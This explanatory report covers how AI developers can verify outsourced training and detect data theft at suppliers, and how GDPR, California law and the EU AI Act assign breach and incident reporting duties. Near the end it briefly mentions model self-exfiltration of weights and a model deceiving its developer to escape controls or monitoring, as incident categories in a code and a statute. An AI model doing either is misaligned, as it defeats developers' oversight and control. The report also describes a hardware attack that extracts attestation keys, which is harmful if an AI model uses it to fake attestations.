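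*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the need for an allowance for hardware differences in some cases. The trainer calculates more precisely than necessary, rounds the results and records any close rounding decisions. An auditor with a different type of chip follows the recorded decisions and should get exactly the same weights. The method achieved exact agreement for an image model and for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Exact agreement makes forgery much harder, but the auditor still has to repeat the training it wants to check.

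Repeating everything would cost as much as the original job, so most customers would check samples. Suppose a supplier saves 1,000 copies of the weights during training and tampers with a single stretch between two of them. A customer that repeats 20 randomly chosen stretches has a 2 per cent chance of picking the altered one. It would have to repeat half the training to have an even chance. Jia and colleagues suggested checking the stretches in which the weights changed most. That is sensible against someone faking a whole training run, but it may miss a small alteration.

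Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, used memorisation to check what a model was trained on. A model usually predicts text better just after training on it, so a customer can test whether each saved copy shows this slight improvement on the data that the supplier reports using just before saving it. The test takes little compute and can catch a supplier that left out data it claims to have used, but a few hundred extra documents among millions would be much harder to notice.

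In principle, cryptography can prove that every training step was correct without anyone repeating it or seeing the data. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) produced such proofs for an image model with 10 million parameters. The customer could check a proof in a fraction of a second, but the supplier needed about 15 minutes to prove one step. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove, and today's large language models have many thousands of times more parameters.

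Even perfect records show only that the supplier trained on the listed files, not that the labels in them are honest. But if someone identifies a dishonest labeller after a poisoning, the developer can use the records to find out which models were trained on that person's work and at what point in training, and perhaps start again from a copy saved before then. A supplier is unlikely to keep such detailed records, or hand them over, unless its contract requires it.

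### What attested hardware can prove

A developer may also want evidence about the machine that handles its data. Some processors can run a program in a protected area designed to keep the machine's owner from reading it. When the program starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The developer checks the signature on this statement, called an attestation, and confirms that the fingerprint matches that of the software it approved before releasing the key that decrypts its data. Nvidia has offered this feature for AI training and use since its H100 chips.

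Attestation would reveal some tampering that a supplier does not report. If an intruder replaced the training program before it started, the fingerprint would change and the developer could refuse to send its files. An intruder elsewhere on the supplier's network would find only encrypted data. But attestation normally describes the software when it starts. It does not show whether that software has a fault, whether someone is using a stolen but valid password to send it commands, or whether the training data is poisoned.

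People with physical access to the machine can also undermine attestation. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto, Berrios and colleagues placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors and showed that an attacker could also use the keys to undermine Nvidia's protection. With such a key, a supplier could send the developer a valid attestation for an unprotected machine.

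Intel and AMD do not promise to withstand attacks of this kind, which require attaching a device to the server. A remote attacker cannot do that, so attested hardware protects better against remote break-ins, like those Fireworks described, than against a dishonest supplier or cloud company, which can open its own machines. A developer that distrusts the data center's owner needs some assurance about who can enter the building.

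### Marked secrets and the Dragos test

None of these methods detects someone quietly copying data. To detect that, a developer can plant a canary token, which is a password, key or web address that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Uber's alerts did not trigger because the intruder used a credential that the supplier also used for real work, whereas any use of a planted key is suspicious.

The security company Dragos ran a large test of what customers can detect when a supplier says nothing, as *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported on 19 November. The test concerned hosting firms, which hold customers' data in much the same way as training suppliers do. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes the method. From July to November, researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt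 contained web links that appeared in no other prompt and credentials such as keys to Amazon Web Services cloud accounts. The keys worked, but the accounts were empty. When someone used a key or opened a link, Dragos could look up which prompt it came from, when it had sent that prompt and to which service.

Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting firms. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July, and none of the firms knew they had been breached until Dragos told them. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the firms processed them alongside the bait.

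In the largest theft, attackers took every request Dragos sent to one firm during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 cloud keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, searched for more credentials and attempted to add their own users to the accounts. A developer whose marked key was among those stolen could have started replacing its real keys the same day, before the hosting firm knew anything was wrong.

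Some prompts leaked without a break-in. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) ("Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter"), a guide by the volunteer-run site anoni.net, reports that Dragos also tested a marketplace where the cheapest seller gets each request. Sellers could read and keep customers' prompts just by switching on logging. Some, who appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, tried the planted log-in details on servers Dragos had set up to watch them.

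### What happened to promises not to keep data

Many hosting firms offer "zero data retention", a promise not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. In two of the three break-ins, some of the stolen requests had this setting. Constantin quotes Moore as saying, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". An intruder may be able to copy requests as they arrive, before the firm deletes them. Not storing data, the default for Fireworks's main products, therefore gives little protection against an intruder who remains in the system.

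After the findings, OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many hosting firms, announced on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three firms. It had also withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the entry points through which firms offer particular models. Some of those withdrawals were precautionary. OpenRouter said it had notified all potentially affected customers, was adapting the Dragos method for regular use, and had seen nothing in the findings that showed a break-in at OpenRouter itself.

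Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has publicly named the firms. OpenRouter links to announcements by three hosting firms, Novita, Phala and Together, but does not identify them as the three it removed or the three that Dragos found. It says some affected firms have published nothing. A developer that uses one of these firms through OpenRouter should have received a notice, but one that buys from the firm directly depends on the firm to tell it.

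### What a planted secret can and cannot prove

A used key is stronger evidence than an opened link, because security software often opens links to see whether they are dangerous. Dragos found that one Chinese AI laboratory's systems had extracted web addresses from more than half the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. That could be theft, training on customers' data, or something more ordinary. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that responded to OpenRouter's announcement, said its security monitoring had collected addresses from some requests and automatically visited some of those addresses, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件*. MiniMax said it had switched the system off for the affected routes, deleted the addresses from its security logs, and found no sign of prompts or answers reaching outsiders beyond those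 visits.

Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious and advised users to replace any secrets they had sent to three of those models, treating them as leaked. This is probably the better response for the customer, since even a private web address may give access to a file. But MiniMax may be right that nobody stole anything, and a supplier will soon become less willing to talk if a developer accuses it of a breach every time a scanner opens a link.

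A planted key also may not identify the firm that leaked it, because a request sent through OpenRouter or a reseller can pass through several companies, each of which can read the full text. The key shows which prompt leaked and when. To identify the firm, a developer would have to send differently marked prompts directly to each company, but many subcontractors do not accept direct customers.

Small tests can miss a theft. About 200 cloud keys out of nearly two million prompts is roughly one key per 10,000 prompts. At that rate, a developer that had scattered 1,000 marked prompts over the same services and months would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of catching the theft. Sending them all to the one firm it cared about would have improved its chances, but the marked prompts would still have had to be there at the right time. Together dates its own leak to June and July 2026, so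 a test that began in July could not have shown what happened in June.

Detection also depends on the thief trying to use the planted keys. The attackers in the largest theft were looking for credentials and tried them quickly. Someone who broke into a supplier such as Mercor to learn how a rival trains its models might copy the instructions and ignore the keys. Nobody knows how many thieves read Dragos's prompts without trying the secrets in them, so the three break-ins are a minimum.

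For data of that kind, a developer can mark the training examples themselves. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) made barely visible changes to images that left a statistical trace in any model trained on them. They could detect the trace with high confidence even when only 1 per cent of a model's training images were marked. A developer might use a similar method to show that a competitor had trained on the developer's stolen or resold data, but only once the competitor had released a model. The method also has a better record with images than with the written questions and grades that labelling firms now produce.

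Planted secrets could also test whether a supplier reports problems. A developer could put a harmless marked key into a few labelling tasks where a careful worker would see that it doesn't belong. If the worker tells the supplier and the supplier tells the developer, the route for real alerts works. If the developer hears nothing, either the workers didn't notice the key or someone didn't pass the report on, and the developer can ask which happened. The developer would have to remove the keys before training, since models can memorise them, and make sure that no worker loses pay for pausing to report one.

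## Personal data law: the supplier tells the customer, the customer tells the regulator

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force across the European Union since 2018, gives each company in a chain that handles personal data a role and sets out whom it must warn of a breach. A developer therefore does not have to rely on planted keys or a supplier's goodwill to learn that personal data is at risk. The GDPR also binds companies outside the EU that offer services to people in it, so an American developer with users in Spain has to follow it. A company that breaks the rules on suppliers or breach notices can be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

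### Controllers, processors and sub-processors

Personal data is any information about an identifiable person. A controller decides why and how to use it, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. In the health-chatbot example, the developer chose to have nurses grade answers to its users' questions, so it is the controller. The labelling supplier is a processor, and the cloud company that stores the files for the supplier is a sub-processor, meaning a processor that another processor has hired. The EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) points out that the GDPR's definition of a processor covers every such firm, however far down the chain.

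A subcontractor's duty to report depends on what it handles, which makes the staffing firm's role harder to determine. If the firm only finds and pays the nurses, it never handles the users' questions and has no duties concerning them. If it also opens the nurses' tasks to check their work, it becomes a sub-processor. Either way, it is the controller of its own records about the nurses. The developer may not know which of these arrangements it has.

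A company's role depends on the facts, whatever the contract calls it, and suppliers sometimes claim to be controllers rather than processors. Google considered itself the controller of the diagnostic data from its office software, which records how customers' staff use the programs. A Dutch government assessment found that this arrangement created high privacy risks, and after negotiations in 2021 Google agreed to act as a processor for most of the data.

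That dispute was mainly about what Google could do with the data, but a company's role also determines whom it must tell about a breach. A processor must tell its customer, while a controller must tell the regulator and sometimes the people concerned. The GDPR does not require a controller to tell a customer with an interest in the same files. If the labelling supplier starts using the chatbot's conversations to train its own product, it has decided on a purpose for itself, so the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use. If a thief then took only the supplier's own training copy, the supplier could argue that it did not have to notify the developer. The developer would reply, probably correctly, that the supplier had no right to make the copy, but it would first have to learn of the theft.

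### How far down the chain a developer must look

Under Article 28, a processor may hire another processor only with the controller's written authorisation. The developer can approve each firm for a particular task, in which case the supplier must treat silence as a refusal. The developer can instead give general authorisation, usually with a list of approved firms. The supplier must then give the developer enough notice of any change to object.

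The supplier must also impose the same data protection duties on the firm it hires, through a "flow-down clause". If that firm fails to meet them, the supplier remains fully liable to the developer. A developer with no contract with the cloud company can therefore claim its losses from the supplier, which gives the supplier a reason to choose the firm carefully. But this liability does not make a warning reach the developer any sooner.

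Denmark's data protection regulator asked the EDPB how many of the firms in the chain a controller has to know. The EDPB answered in its 2024 opinion that the controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor available at all times, even for low-risk work. The supplier must provide these details without being asked and keep them up to date. The EDPB's reasons included that controllers need to react quickly to breaches along the chain, and that a firm in the middle may be unreachable, unwilling or insolvent. Customers of the labelling supplier Sama could face this problem now that it is winding down.

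This would have helped some customers of Fireworks, which has not publicly named the cloud company involved in its second break-in. If that company held personal data for which a customer was the controller under the GDPR, the customer should have had the company's name before the attack. However, the list mainly helps the developer contact the cloud company, which may still not know that the developer exists.

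The Board did not require controllers to collect every contract between a supplier and its subcontractors. A controller may rely on what its supplier provides, and should ask for more if the information looks incomplete or the processing is risky. Thousands of health questions would surely justify asking for more. This limit on paperwork is reasonable for ordinary work, but a developer could have a complete and accurate list of sub-processors and never discover that one sub-processor's contract lacks the reporting clause.

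### When the 72 hours begin

Article 33 requires the processor to notify the controller "without undue delay after becoming aware" of a breach, as quoted in GDPR.eu's *Art. 33 GDPR*, but sets no limit in hours. If the controller misses its own 72-hour limit for telling the regulator, it must explain why. The controller may send the details in stages, and it must keep a record of every breach, including those it does not report because they are unlikely to put anyone at risk.

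The EDPB's guidelines on breach notification give examples of how its test of reasonable certainty applies. A company that loses an unencrypted USB stick is aware of the breach when it realises the stick is gone, even if it cannot tell whether anyone has read the data. A company is aware at once if a stranger sends it proof that he has received its customers' data by mistake.

When a breach happens at a processor, the EDPB says the controller is in principle aware of it once the processor has reported it to the controller. The processor should report the breach without first assessing how serious it is, because that is the controller's job. In a draft of October 2017, European regulators proposed a stricter rule that would have treated the controller as aware as soon as its processor was. This would have given controllers a strong reason to demand fast warnings, but a controller could have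 missed its deadline before hearing about the breach, and the regulators dropped the proposal.

A controller cannot always rely on the gentler rule. In December 2020 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 over a bug that had made some users' private posts public. An outside contractor received a report of the bug on 26 December 2018. On 3 January, Twitter's American company, which was the processor, recognised that it might be a personal data breach. But staff left the data protection officer off the internal ticket, so the Irish company, which was the controller, learned of it only on 7 January and notified the regulator the next day. The commission decided that the Irish company should have known by 3 January, because a controller must have an effective reporting process with its processor. The two companies belonged to the same group, and a regulator might be more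 lenient towards a developer with an unrelated supplier, but a developer that has never checked how its supplier would contact it is still taking a risk.

Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people concerned without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. There is no fixed deadline. The controller need not tell them individually if encryption made the stolen data unreadable to the thief, if the controller has since removed the high risk, or if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. In that last case, it must make a public announcement or inform them in another equally effective way.

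### A theft in the health-chatbot chain

Suppose a thief copies the chatbot users' questions from the supplier's rented storage, and that the users live in Europe. The cloud company finds the supplier's key on a criminal website and checks its logs. Events might then run like this:

| Day | Event | Duty that follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, day 1 | The thief copies the files | None yet, as nobody knows |
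| Wednesday, day 3 | The cloud company becomes reasonably certain of the theft | Notify without undue delay |
| Thursday, day 4 | The cloud company tells the supplier | The supplier must notify the developer without undue delay |
| Monday, day 8, 10:00 | The supplier finishes working out whose files they were and tells the developer | The developer's 72 hours begin |
| Thursday, day 11, 10:00 | The 72 hours end | The developer must have told the regulator, where feasible |

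The regulator learns of the theft ten days after it happened, and the developer has still met its deadline. The weak point is the supplier's four-day wait, from Thursday to Monday, which a regulator could decide was undue delay. The EDPB recommends prompt notice with further details to follow, so the supplier should have told the developer on Thursday that its files might have been stolen. The supplier might answer that it had 40 customers in the same storage and did not want to alarm 39 of them unnecessarily.

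It is also unclear whom the cloud company should have told. Article 33 requires a "processor" to notify the controller. Read literally, the cloud company, as a processor, should have notified the developer, which is the controller. In practice, contracts normally require each company to notify only the one that hired it, and the cloud company may not know whose files it stores. A contract could require it to copy in the developer, if the supplier is willing to share the developer's contact address.

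The developer would then have to decide whether to tell its users. Health questions are among the most sensitive kinds of data, so it probably should, unless the files contained nothing that could identify anyone. It might also have to notify several regulators. A company with an establishment in the EU can usually deal with one lead regulator. The EDPB revised its guidelines in 2023 to make clear that a company without an EU establishment must notify the regulator in every member state where affected people live, even if it has appointed a representative in the EU. An American developer in that position could have to send more than twenty notices within the same 72 hours.

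### A proposal for 96 hours

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing these rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Controllers would have 96 hours to report a breach instead of 72, and would have to report only breaches "likely to result in a high risk" (LexBlog, 2025). They must currently report all breaches except those unlikely to cause any risk.

This has not become law, so the limit is still 72 hours. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook*. It too wants 96 hours, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that final negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. On 7 December the Swedish business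 federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in the largest party group had paused the Parliament's work.

The longer deadline has support beyond business. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, Europe's data protection authorities backed both it and the higher threshold in February 2026. A regulator that receives fewer trivial reports can spend more time on serious ones. The changes would matter less for outsourced work than they appear to, because under the Commission's proposal the supplier would still have to report every personal data breach to the developer, which would then decide whether the risk was high.

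### California: tell the owner immediately

California's breach law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025), also divides the duty to report between the data's owner and its holder. A business that holds personal information it does not own must notify the owner "immediately following discovery" if an unauthorised person has, or probably has, acquired the information. The owner must then tell the affected Californians.

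Until the end of 2025 the owner had to do so without unreasonable delay. Since 1 January 2026 it has had 30 calendar days from "discovery or notification of the data breach". The owner may take longer if the police need a delay, or if it needs more time to establish the extent of the breach and restore its systems. Five other states have a 30-day limit, including Colorado, Florida and Maine, according to Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements*.

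| | GDPR | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier tells customer | Without undue delay after becoming aware | Immediately after discovery |
| Customer tells the authorities | Within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk is unlikely | Within 15 days of telling residents, if there are more than 500 of them |
| Customer tells the people affected | Without undue delay, if the risk is high | Within 30 days, with exceptions |
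| Data covered | Any information about an identifiable person | A name with an item on a list, or log-in details for an online account |

A European regulator often learns of a breach before the public does and can order a company to inform people. California's attorney general may receive a copy of the notice two weeks after residents receive theirs. However, DWT's *California* notes that the state applies no test of likely harm, so a company cannot withhold notice because it thinks the thief will not use the data.

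The list of covered items is much narrower than the European definition. It includes Social Security, passport and driving-licence numbers, medical information, and biometric data used to identify people. An ordinary photograph does not count unless someone uses or stores it for facial recognition. The pictures that iRobot's labellers posted on Facebook would probably not have required notice under this law, even though they showed people in their bathrooms. In the chatbot chain, a question about someone's depression would count only if the stolen file also held that person's name. Even then, a lawyer might argue over whether a user's message to a chatbot is "medical information", which the law defines partly by reference to health care professionals.

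### Was Uber late?

Uber's notice about the stolen driving licences was posted on the California attorney general's website, so the 30-day limit is a natural test of it. The result depends on which event started the 30 days:

| If the 30 days began on | They ended on | The notice of 10 November came on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 October, when the supplier told Uber | 8 November | Day 32 |
| 13 October, when Uber found that personal data was involved | 12 November | Day 28 |

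Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025) interprets the law as starting the owner's 30 days when the supplier notifies the owner. On that reading, Uber was two days late, or one day late if it could move a Sunday deadline to Monday.

But the supplier's message may not have been notice of a "data breach" under California's definition, which requires that someone acquired personal information. According to Reuters' *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026), published by the Deccan Chronicle, the supplier told Uber that someone had used the credentials to access Uber's account with the supplier. Uber could say that it learned of a break-in that day and of a data breach four days later. It could also rely on the exception for establishing the extent of a breach, since it had to work out whose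 licences were in the storage. These arguments are fairly strong, and no court or regulator has publicly ruled on them. It is also unclear when Uber sent the notices, since the date on a letter may not be the date it went out.

The supplier's duty to tell Uber immediately is uncertain for a different reason. The duty applies to a business that "maintains" the data, and Uber has said that its own Cloud Security team oversaw the storage. If the supplier only had a key to that storage, it might not have maintained the data, and the duty might not have applied. Developers that keep files in their own storage get better access records, as Uber did, but they may lose this legal right to a warning. A contract can restore it by requiring the supplier to report any compromised credential, wherever the files are.

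California does not require the notice to name the supplier, and Uber's notice did not name it. A driver who wanted to know which company had lost the credentials had to find out from the press.

### Weights, instructions and poisoned data

Neither law covers a developer's secrets as such, even when they are stored with personal data. Scale AI's open documents fell partly within the European definition because some of them listed workers' names and private email addresses. If the GDPR applied, Scale was probably the controller of its workers' details, so any notice would have gone to a regulator and perhaps the workers. Google would have had no right under the GDPR to be told that its manuals were in the same folder.

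Stolen model weights are a less clear case, because a model can memorise its training data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model does not contain personal data, since it stores only numerical relationships between fragments of words. That December the European board took a different view, saying that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, and that regulators should judge this case by case. If the health chatbot could repeat a user's question together with her name, someone who copied its weights would have copied personal data, and the supplier would have to tell the developer. If it could not, the GDPR would not require the supplier to report the theft, even if the model had cost millions to train. The supplier would have to test the model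 to find out, and would have little reason to do so if it preferred not to report the theft.

Poisoning can also fall within the GDPR. The EDPB counts unauthorised alteration of personal data as a breach, even if nobody has stolen anything. An intruder who changes the label on a named patient's scan from "tumour" to "clear" has altered personal data, and this endangers the patient if a doctor might see that record. But an attacker who adds 250 invented documents to a training set has not altered anyone's data. A nurse who gives top marks to every answer recommending a particular drug probably hasn't either, because her grades describe the chatbot's answers and not the users. A supplier could discover either kind of poisoning and have no duty under these laws to warn the developer before it trained on the data.

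## AI laws: whose incident is it when outsiders did the work?

The EU, California and New York each have a law that makes some AI developers report serious incidents to the authorities. These laws cover only a little of what data protection law misses, such as stolen weights and poisoned training data, though in principle they could cover it because they concern AI models and systems. The company behind the model must report, but its suppliers have no duty to warn it. Only the EU's rules call for a report on stolen weights when nobody has come to harm.

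### Who counts as the provider

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on the "provider" of an AI system or model. *Article 25*, in the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the Act, defines a provider as a company that develops a system, or has others develop one, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. In the health-chatbot example, the developer is therefore the provider, even if a supplier ran all the training and nurses the developer has never met wrote all the grades. The supplier is not a provider, because the chatbot doesn't carry its name.

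According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system already on sale, or substantially modifies one, also becomes its provider. The same applies to anyone who changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. The original provider must generally tell the new one about known limitations and "failure modes", which would presumably include a backdoor it knew about.

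The Act's rules on supplier agreements and data poisoning apply only to high-risk systems. The Act also has two duties to report serious incidents, one for high-risk systems and one for the largest general-purpose models. A system can be high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in one annex, such as hiring or marking exams, or if it is a safety component of a product regulated by laws listed in another, such as a medical device. An ordinary health chatbot might fall under neither annex. But if the developer sold hospitals a version that decides which emergency patients doctors should see first, that version would be high-risk, because emergency triage is a listed use.

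### A written agreement that need not mention security

Under Article 25(4), the Act's main rule on suppliers, the provider of a high-risk system must make a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for that system. The agreement must specify "the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" for the provider to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a study from a Brussels think tank, notes that this rule covers companies that supply inputs as well as the operators of high-risk systems. It adds that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles.

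The triage developer would need an agreement with the firm that trains its model, since the Act's preamble lists model training, retraining and testing as examples of the services covered. The preamble does not mention data labelling, but labelling probably counts among the "other aspects of model development" it also lists. It is less clear whether the staffing firm that finds the nurses is covered, because it has no contract with the developer and Article 25(4), unlike the GDPR, does not require a supplier to pass its duties on to the firms it hires.

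The rule exempts anyone who offers tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, except for general-purpose AI models. The maintainers of LiteLLM's free library would therefore need no agreement with the developers who install it. A labelling supplier that runs LiteLLM would still need an agreement with the developer it supplies, and that agreement could require the supplier to report that attackers had compromised a library it uses.

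Article 25(4) doesn't mention break-ins, leaks, alerts or deadlines. An agreement between two firms that covered only test results and technical documents might well satisfy it.

A developer that wanted more information from its supplier could also point to the European Commission's *Article 15*, which requires high-risk systems to have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. The provider is responsible for this even if the attack happens at a labelling firm. It can't respond to an attack it hasn't heard about, so a notice of suspected poisoning is arguably part of the "necessary information". The supplier could reply that the Act leaves the two firms to decide what is necessary. This seems a weak answer where poisoning is a realistic danger, because a developer can rarely find it by testing the finished model.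 Article 15 doesn't, however, require anyone to report a poisoning attack to the authorities.

The July 2026 amendments made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* had reported this change while lawmakers were still negotiating. Large companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The new clause covers the obligations of "providers and operators". The Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer (an organisation that uses the system), authorised representative, importer or distributor. A firm that only labels data or trains a model for someone else is none of these. Regulators could therefore fine the developer for a missing agreement, but it is doubtful whether they could fine the supplier.

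The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, may also publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. A clause on security notices in those terms would help small developers, which rarely have the bargaining power to write their own.

### Postponed until December 2027 or August 2028

Neither article applies yet. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, unlike the data protection part, became law in July 2026, and it delayed the main rules for high-risk systems. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), those rules start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. The triage developer could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely if it started selling its system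 in November 2027 and made no significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes.

It is less clear when the duty to report serious incidents takes effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026, and the amendments did not change that date. But the duty applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A provider could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report until then. Guidance from the Commission might have settled the point. The Act required it by August 2025, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft on a page written after the amendments.

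### What a serious incident is

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system on the EU market to report a serious incident to the authority that supervises such products in the country where the incident happened. Some providers report to the AI Office instead, mainly those that build both a general-purpose model and the system that runs on it.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The firm notes that businesses have criticised several of these terms as vague.

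The word "indirectly" covers some harm that begins with a supplier. Suppose a dishonest nurse's grades taught the triage system to treat chest pain in young women as harmless, and a patient died after the system sent her to the back of the queue. The developer would have to report the death, no matter who wrote the grades. If the supplier caught the nurse before the hospital started using the system, nobody would have to report anything under Article 73.

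The time limit starts when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, not when the supplier does. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it can't reach the provider, for instance because the provider has not answered within 24 hours. A hospital might therefore have to report the death itself. Article 73 has no corresponding rule for the companies that helped to build the system.

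### The largest general-purpose models

The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025; Italian for "Draft EU Commission guidelines") leaves out incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models, which have separate rules. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The Act adds duties for those that pose "systemic risk", and presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 calculations (a one followed by 25 zeros). In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the detailed rules expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

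The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out those duties. The provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article makes no exception for rented machines, so a developer that trains in someone else's data centre is still responsible for security there.

The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in July 2025. A company that hasn't signed must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

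The Code's time limits largely match those of Article 73, except that the Code adds one for security breaches:

| What happened | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Largest general-purpose models (Code) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
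| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread | 15 days |

The five-day limit also covers "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. Each time limit in the Code starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. The first report may be incomplete, but the signatory then updates it at least every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

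### What the Code asks of suppliers

The Code binds only its signatories, but a few of its measures affect suppliers. Signatories must help "other third parties" to report incidents by telling them about any direct reporting channels. Training suppliers and labellers would count as third parties. They do not have to use these channels, and the measure does not require a signatory to create one if none exists.

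*GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, lists protecting unreleased model parameters and guarding against insider threats among the Code's security requirements. For insider threats, the Code's security appendix says signatories should run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased parameters. The appendix also calls for a register of every device and location that holds the parameters, and for checks of the training data for signs of tampering. A developer can't complete that register without asking its training supplier where the copies are, including any on a subcontractor's machines.

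The Code also gives examples of a healthy attitude to risk within a company, one of which is that the signatory does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks acquired through work "performed for the Signatory". Read broadly, this could protect a labeller employed by a supplier. But it covers only what people tell the authorities, so a labeller who wanted to warn the developer would need some other protection.

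The Code's preamble acknowledges that the information needed to understand an incident is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten by the time the signatory learns of the incident. When a supplier does the training, much of that information will be in the supplier's logs. A signatory that wants to be able to explain the cause of a theft therefore has to make sure beforehand that the supplier keeps those logs.

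### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

Fine-tuning someone else's general-purpose model can make a company the provider of the resulting model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats companies that fine-tune as a separate group between those that build the original models and those that build products on them. Under a rule of thumb in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, companies that fine-tune count as providers only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. The new provider's duties cover only its modification.

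Few companies will get near that. The computing power needed to train a given model grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, another company would have to fine-tune the model on more than 5 trillion to get there. A large fine-tuning job of 100 million tokens would use one fifty-thousandth of that.

If a supplier fine-tunes a model for a customer, the customer rather than the supplier could become a provider, because the model goes on the market under the customer's name. Fireworks would not become the provider of 10,000 customers' models simply by running their training jobs. Most of those customers would not become providers either, so the reporting rules for the largest models would not apply to them or to Fireworks. Fireworks said that the October break-in had exposed some customers' "incomplete models". The AI Act probably required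 no report about these models unless one of them was exceptionally large.

Under the separate rule for high-risk systems, a company that fine-tunes an ordinary chatbot for emergency triage becomes the provider of such a system because it has changed the chatbot's purpose, however little computing power it used.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "frontier developers", defined as developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations (ten times the EU's threshold). These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

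The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, which broadly means that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways;
- the developer loses control of the model and this causes death or injury;
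- the model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

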